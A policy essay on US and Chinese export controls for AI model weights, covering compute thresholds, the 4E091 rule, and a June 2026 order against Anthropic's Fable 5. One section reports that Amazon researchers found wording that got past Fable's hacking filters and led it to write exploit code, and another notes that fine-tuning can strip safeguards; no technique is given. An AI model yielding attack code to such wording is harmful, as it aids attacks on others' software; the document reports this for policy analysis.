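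The free-speech argument is weaker for weights than for source code. Campaigners in the 1990s legally exported an encryption program by printing its source code in books, which volunteers in Norway scanned and turned back into software. At 2,500 one-byte weights to a page, DeepSeek-V3 would fill about 268 million pages, and a reader would learn no ideas from them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) concludes that it is unclear whether weights are speech. Bernstein and Junger also wanted to publish their code. A company that keeps its weights secret can't easily argue that a licence rule prevents it from publishing them, but developers of open-weight models have a better claim.

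Anyone with a home computer could use encryption software at full strength, but a frontier model needs a server full of expensive chips. Chip controls therefore reduce what people abroad can do with copied weights, while encryption controls had no similar hardware limit to back them up. The best models can also find security flaws and write working attacks, whereas strong encryption hid messages from intelligence agencies. A judge who followed *Junger* and considered what the code does might well accept stricter rules for models than for encryption.

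### ECCN 4E091

BIS first put weights on the control list in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, under ECCN 4E091. As Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains, the entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any used for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The entry did not cover the architecture or other code. The threshold came from a 2023 executive order that required developers to report training runs of that size. BIS believed that no existing model had passed it.

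BIS exempted three groups of models. The first was any model with published weights. The second was closed models built on published ones, as long as the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The third was closed models trained with less compute than the largest published model.

Suppose the largest published model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. A company that fine-tunes it in secret with another 1.5 × 10^25 needs no licence to export the weights, because that is below the allowance of 10% of the original, which is 2 × 10^25. If it uses 3 × 10^25, it needs a licence, because it exceeds the allowance and its total is above the published model's. A company that trains its own closed model from scratch with 1.9 × 10^26 operations needs no licence, because its total is below the published model's. Any developer, including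 a Chinese one, could therefore raise the limit for everybody by publishing a bigger model. This follows from the aim of the exemption, since restricting a model achieves little when a larger one is freely available.

The entry also had its own foreign direct product rule, which extended the controls to weights that a developer had trained abroad on controlled American chips. If a French company had trained a closed model in France using 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a bank in India. Exports to any country required a licence, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial except for a short list of close allies. Even in those countries, BIS would normally refuse a licence for a company with a Chinese parent.

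No company had to apply for a licence, because the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule two days before the compliance date, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* recounts. The entry, 4E091, remained in the printed regulations for another 18 months. BIS formally removed it and its direct product rule on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight confirm, and did not replace them. The removal was part of the same rule that restricted remote access to chips.

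### Training compute as a trigger

A limit on training compute is easy to apply because the developer can estimate the figure before training, from the model's size and the amount of training text. But the limit becomes less accurate over time. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 took about 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026. At Ho's guess of a tenfold gain a year, it took 1.3 × 10^24.

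Training compute is also a poor guide to how capable models of the same age are. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute, so a limit set between their compute totals would have covered only Grok 4. CAISI estimates that V4-Pro is about eight months behind the American frontier, and pretraining it took only a tenth of the compute limit in 4E091.

Counting fine-tuning toward the limit stops a developer from avoiding it by splitting training into stages, but a small amount of further training can change a model greatly. The reasoning stage that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 took only about 5% as many GPU-hours as training V3. A closed developer could train a large published model further in the same way and stay well within the 10% allowance.

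Distillation adds even less to the count. Training V4-Pro once on all the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Chinese developers would use about 0.06% of the limit, assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange. Regulators could try to include the compute used to train the teacher model, but a developer who buys answers through an API does not know that figure.

A limit on training compute also leaves out the compute used to run the model. The danger from a set of weights depends partly on how many chips its holder has, because more chips allow the model to run for longer or more times. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If that reflects a 10% chance on each independent attempt, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success, with no additional training compute.

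In October 2026 the Chinese government published draft export controls on advanced AI that combine several triggers. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists them as 10^26 operations, two trillion weights or a place among the world's top ten models. Counting weights is flawed because a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of them for each token. V4-Pro would be below that threshold, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would be above it. The ranking adjusts over time, since a model drops out of the top ten as better ones appear. But officials would have to choose the leaderboard, and developers can train for the tests.

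Controls based on tests of what a model can do would match the danger more closely, but test results come only after the developer has paid for training, and they depend on how hard the testers try.

### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable went on general sale with filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos had fewer filters and went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software.

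Amazon researchers then found wording that led Fable to identify several security flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government. The government and Anthropic disagree about what followed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that it had refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

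Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence to export either model or release it to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June.

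On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). In its complaint, the company argues that the government exceeded its powers under the export-control statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that dropped the licence requirement for Mythos for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement for Fable remained. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. The government did not need a disputed reading of export law to make this request. OpenAI complied, though it said that this should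 not become the normal procedure.

On 30 June Lutnick ended the requirement for both models, explicitly including deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable the next day with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about flaws in its safeguards. The withdrawal may have left the court in the Legion case with little to decide.

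Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same exploit task to eight other models and that all of them succeeded, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model beyond the order's reach. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had reason to want that result. If the results are accurate, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from Moonshot.

### Whether access is a release

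The Commerce Department relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and on section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for fearing that the models might reach these services, given what they can do, but no precedent for applying section 744.22 to all foreigners worldwide.

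The larger dispute is over what is exported when a foreigner uses a model. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals no technology. Someone who types a question to Fable never sees its weights, architecture or code. In June, BIS's website also still carried its old opinions that cloud services are not exports.

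The government's first reply is that customers can extract some of a model's ability by distillation. The essay in the *Harvard Law Review* answers by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. A skilled person can do this laboriously, yet the rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a release. The comparison applies only to foreigners inside the country, since sending object code abroad is still an export. For customers abroad, the better answer is that distillation never recovers the weights, so even customers who succeed at it do not obtain the item that Lutnick's letter named.

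The second reply is that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that some answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, could meet this definition. The customer plainly receives the answer, so the government would not need to show that the model was released. This is the government's best argument, but it would justify controlling only particular answers. To ban the whole model, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was in dispute. Lutnick's letter also did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

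The order had a sounder basis where it applied to people who handle the weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law, since they are the technology itself. A control limited to weights would not have affected ordinary customers. It would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including researchers the company needed to repair the filters.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless finds the government's case persuasive for a more practical reason. Loveless argues that officials who fear a foreigner could obtain a weapon should stop the export first and argue about the details afterwards. That reasoning supports acting quickly, as an is-informed letter allows, but it does not give BIS power over something that is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to fill that gap.

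Under the November rule on chips, BIS controls a physical chip in a foreign data centre, so the rule does not settle whether BIS can control foreign use of a model hosted in the United States. When a customer in Toronto uses a model running in Virginia, the only American item in Canada is the text of the answer. Sanctions law might provide another route, since the Treasury already bans some cloud services for Russia. However, Congress has exempted "informational materials" from sanctions, and Legion has argued that a model's answers qualify for that exemption.

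### The case for controlling weights, and the objections

At 4 bits each, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights take up about 800 gigabytes. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in under two hours, while pretraining the model on V3's cluster would have taken months. A thief who copied a leading company's weights would avoid the cost of training and catch up in a day. The thief would fall behind again as the company released better models, unless the thief had also learned its methods. No one could undo the loss. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that developers cannot recall released weights and that users can remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning.

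Requiring an export licence for model weights would do little to prevent theft, because spies would ignore the requirement. AI companies already guard their weights for commercial reasons. The requirement would mostly affect lawful activities, such as placing a copy of a model in a foreign data centre or selling one to a foreign government. It would also let prosecutors charge someone for sending weights to China without having to prove the theft of a trade secret.

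Model weights, unlike chips, have no physical chokepoint. An employee can carry them out on a hard drive, and inspectors cannot count the copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work, but only if they apply at the right points. The best opportunity is before release, while one company holds the weights on a few servers, because the company loses control of them once it publishes them.

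The June order also damaged trust among allies. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, President Macron warned at the G7 summit that the American companies would suffer too if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They think few countries can afford to train frontier models, and they advise the others to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers and keep open-weight models as a hedge.

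Much of that hedge would consist of Chinese models. The National Law Review article reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between different companies' models. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, since large users of GPT and Claude often buy directly, but the figure shows that people who can easily switch often choose Chinese models. A control that drives allies to Chinese models works against the aim of keeping the world on American technology.

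### Proposals on open-weight models

US officials' recent interest in open weights has been mainly in Chinese models. In the summer of 2026 some suggested that they would restrict these models in retaliation for distillation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law.

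Export controls are poorly suited to keeping Chinese model weights out of the United States, because they govern what leaves the country and an American who downloads GLM-5.2 is importing it. Putting Z.ai, its developer, on the Entity List did not stop anyone from using its models. To keep the weights out, the government would need sanctions, import rules or liability for companies that host the models.

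Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has argued against open weights on the ground that free models could destroy the revenue that pays for frontier training. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that if customers value the frontier, free models a few months behind are little threat to it, and if they switch, the frontier was not worth its price. But a company could keep the customers who need its best model and still lose so many others that it could not pay for the next one. OpenAI's plan to triple its spending on compute in 2026 suggests that this is not happening yet.

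Others object to limits on American open models. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models regardless of US policy, so stopping American releases would move them to Chinese models. Another Just Security article warns that export controls would end open access by forcing developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, and would do little to prevent misuse inside the United States. It recommends judging each release individually.

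A writer in Tech Policy Press takes a middle position. He or she opposes a ban on open models, foreign or domestic, but wants their developers to have the same duty to reduce foreseeable risks as closed developers. Open developers would find this duty harder to meet because they cannot add a filter after release the way Anthropic did with Fable. In practice, they would have to finish all testing before release and withhold any model that failed.

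If the government required permission to publish weights, the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion would be a useful guide to what judges object to. A law could set written criteria and a deadline for decisions, and let developers appeal to a court. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The June order had none of these features. For closed models, Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish technical limits in a temporary category of the control list, so that developers would know in advance which capabilities concern the government.

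#### China's draft

China may restrict exports of its AI model weights before the United States restricts its own. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the 23 include the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds. The consultation closed on 15 November.

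The ministries would count placing a covered model on servers abroad as an export, but not foreign customers' use of a model through an API or website. This is close to BIS's traditional position and the opposite of Lutnick's. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that technology already in the public domain is exempt and that the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development.

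Exporters must already register transfers of the listed technologies while the ministries make their final decision. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list and suggests that Beijing is collecting data to inform that decision. If officials later refused licences for the largest open models, countries relying on those models as a hedge against Washington would depend on Beijing for new versions, though they could keep using the weights they had already downloaded.
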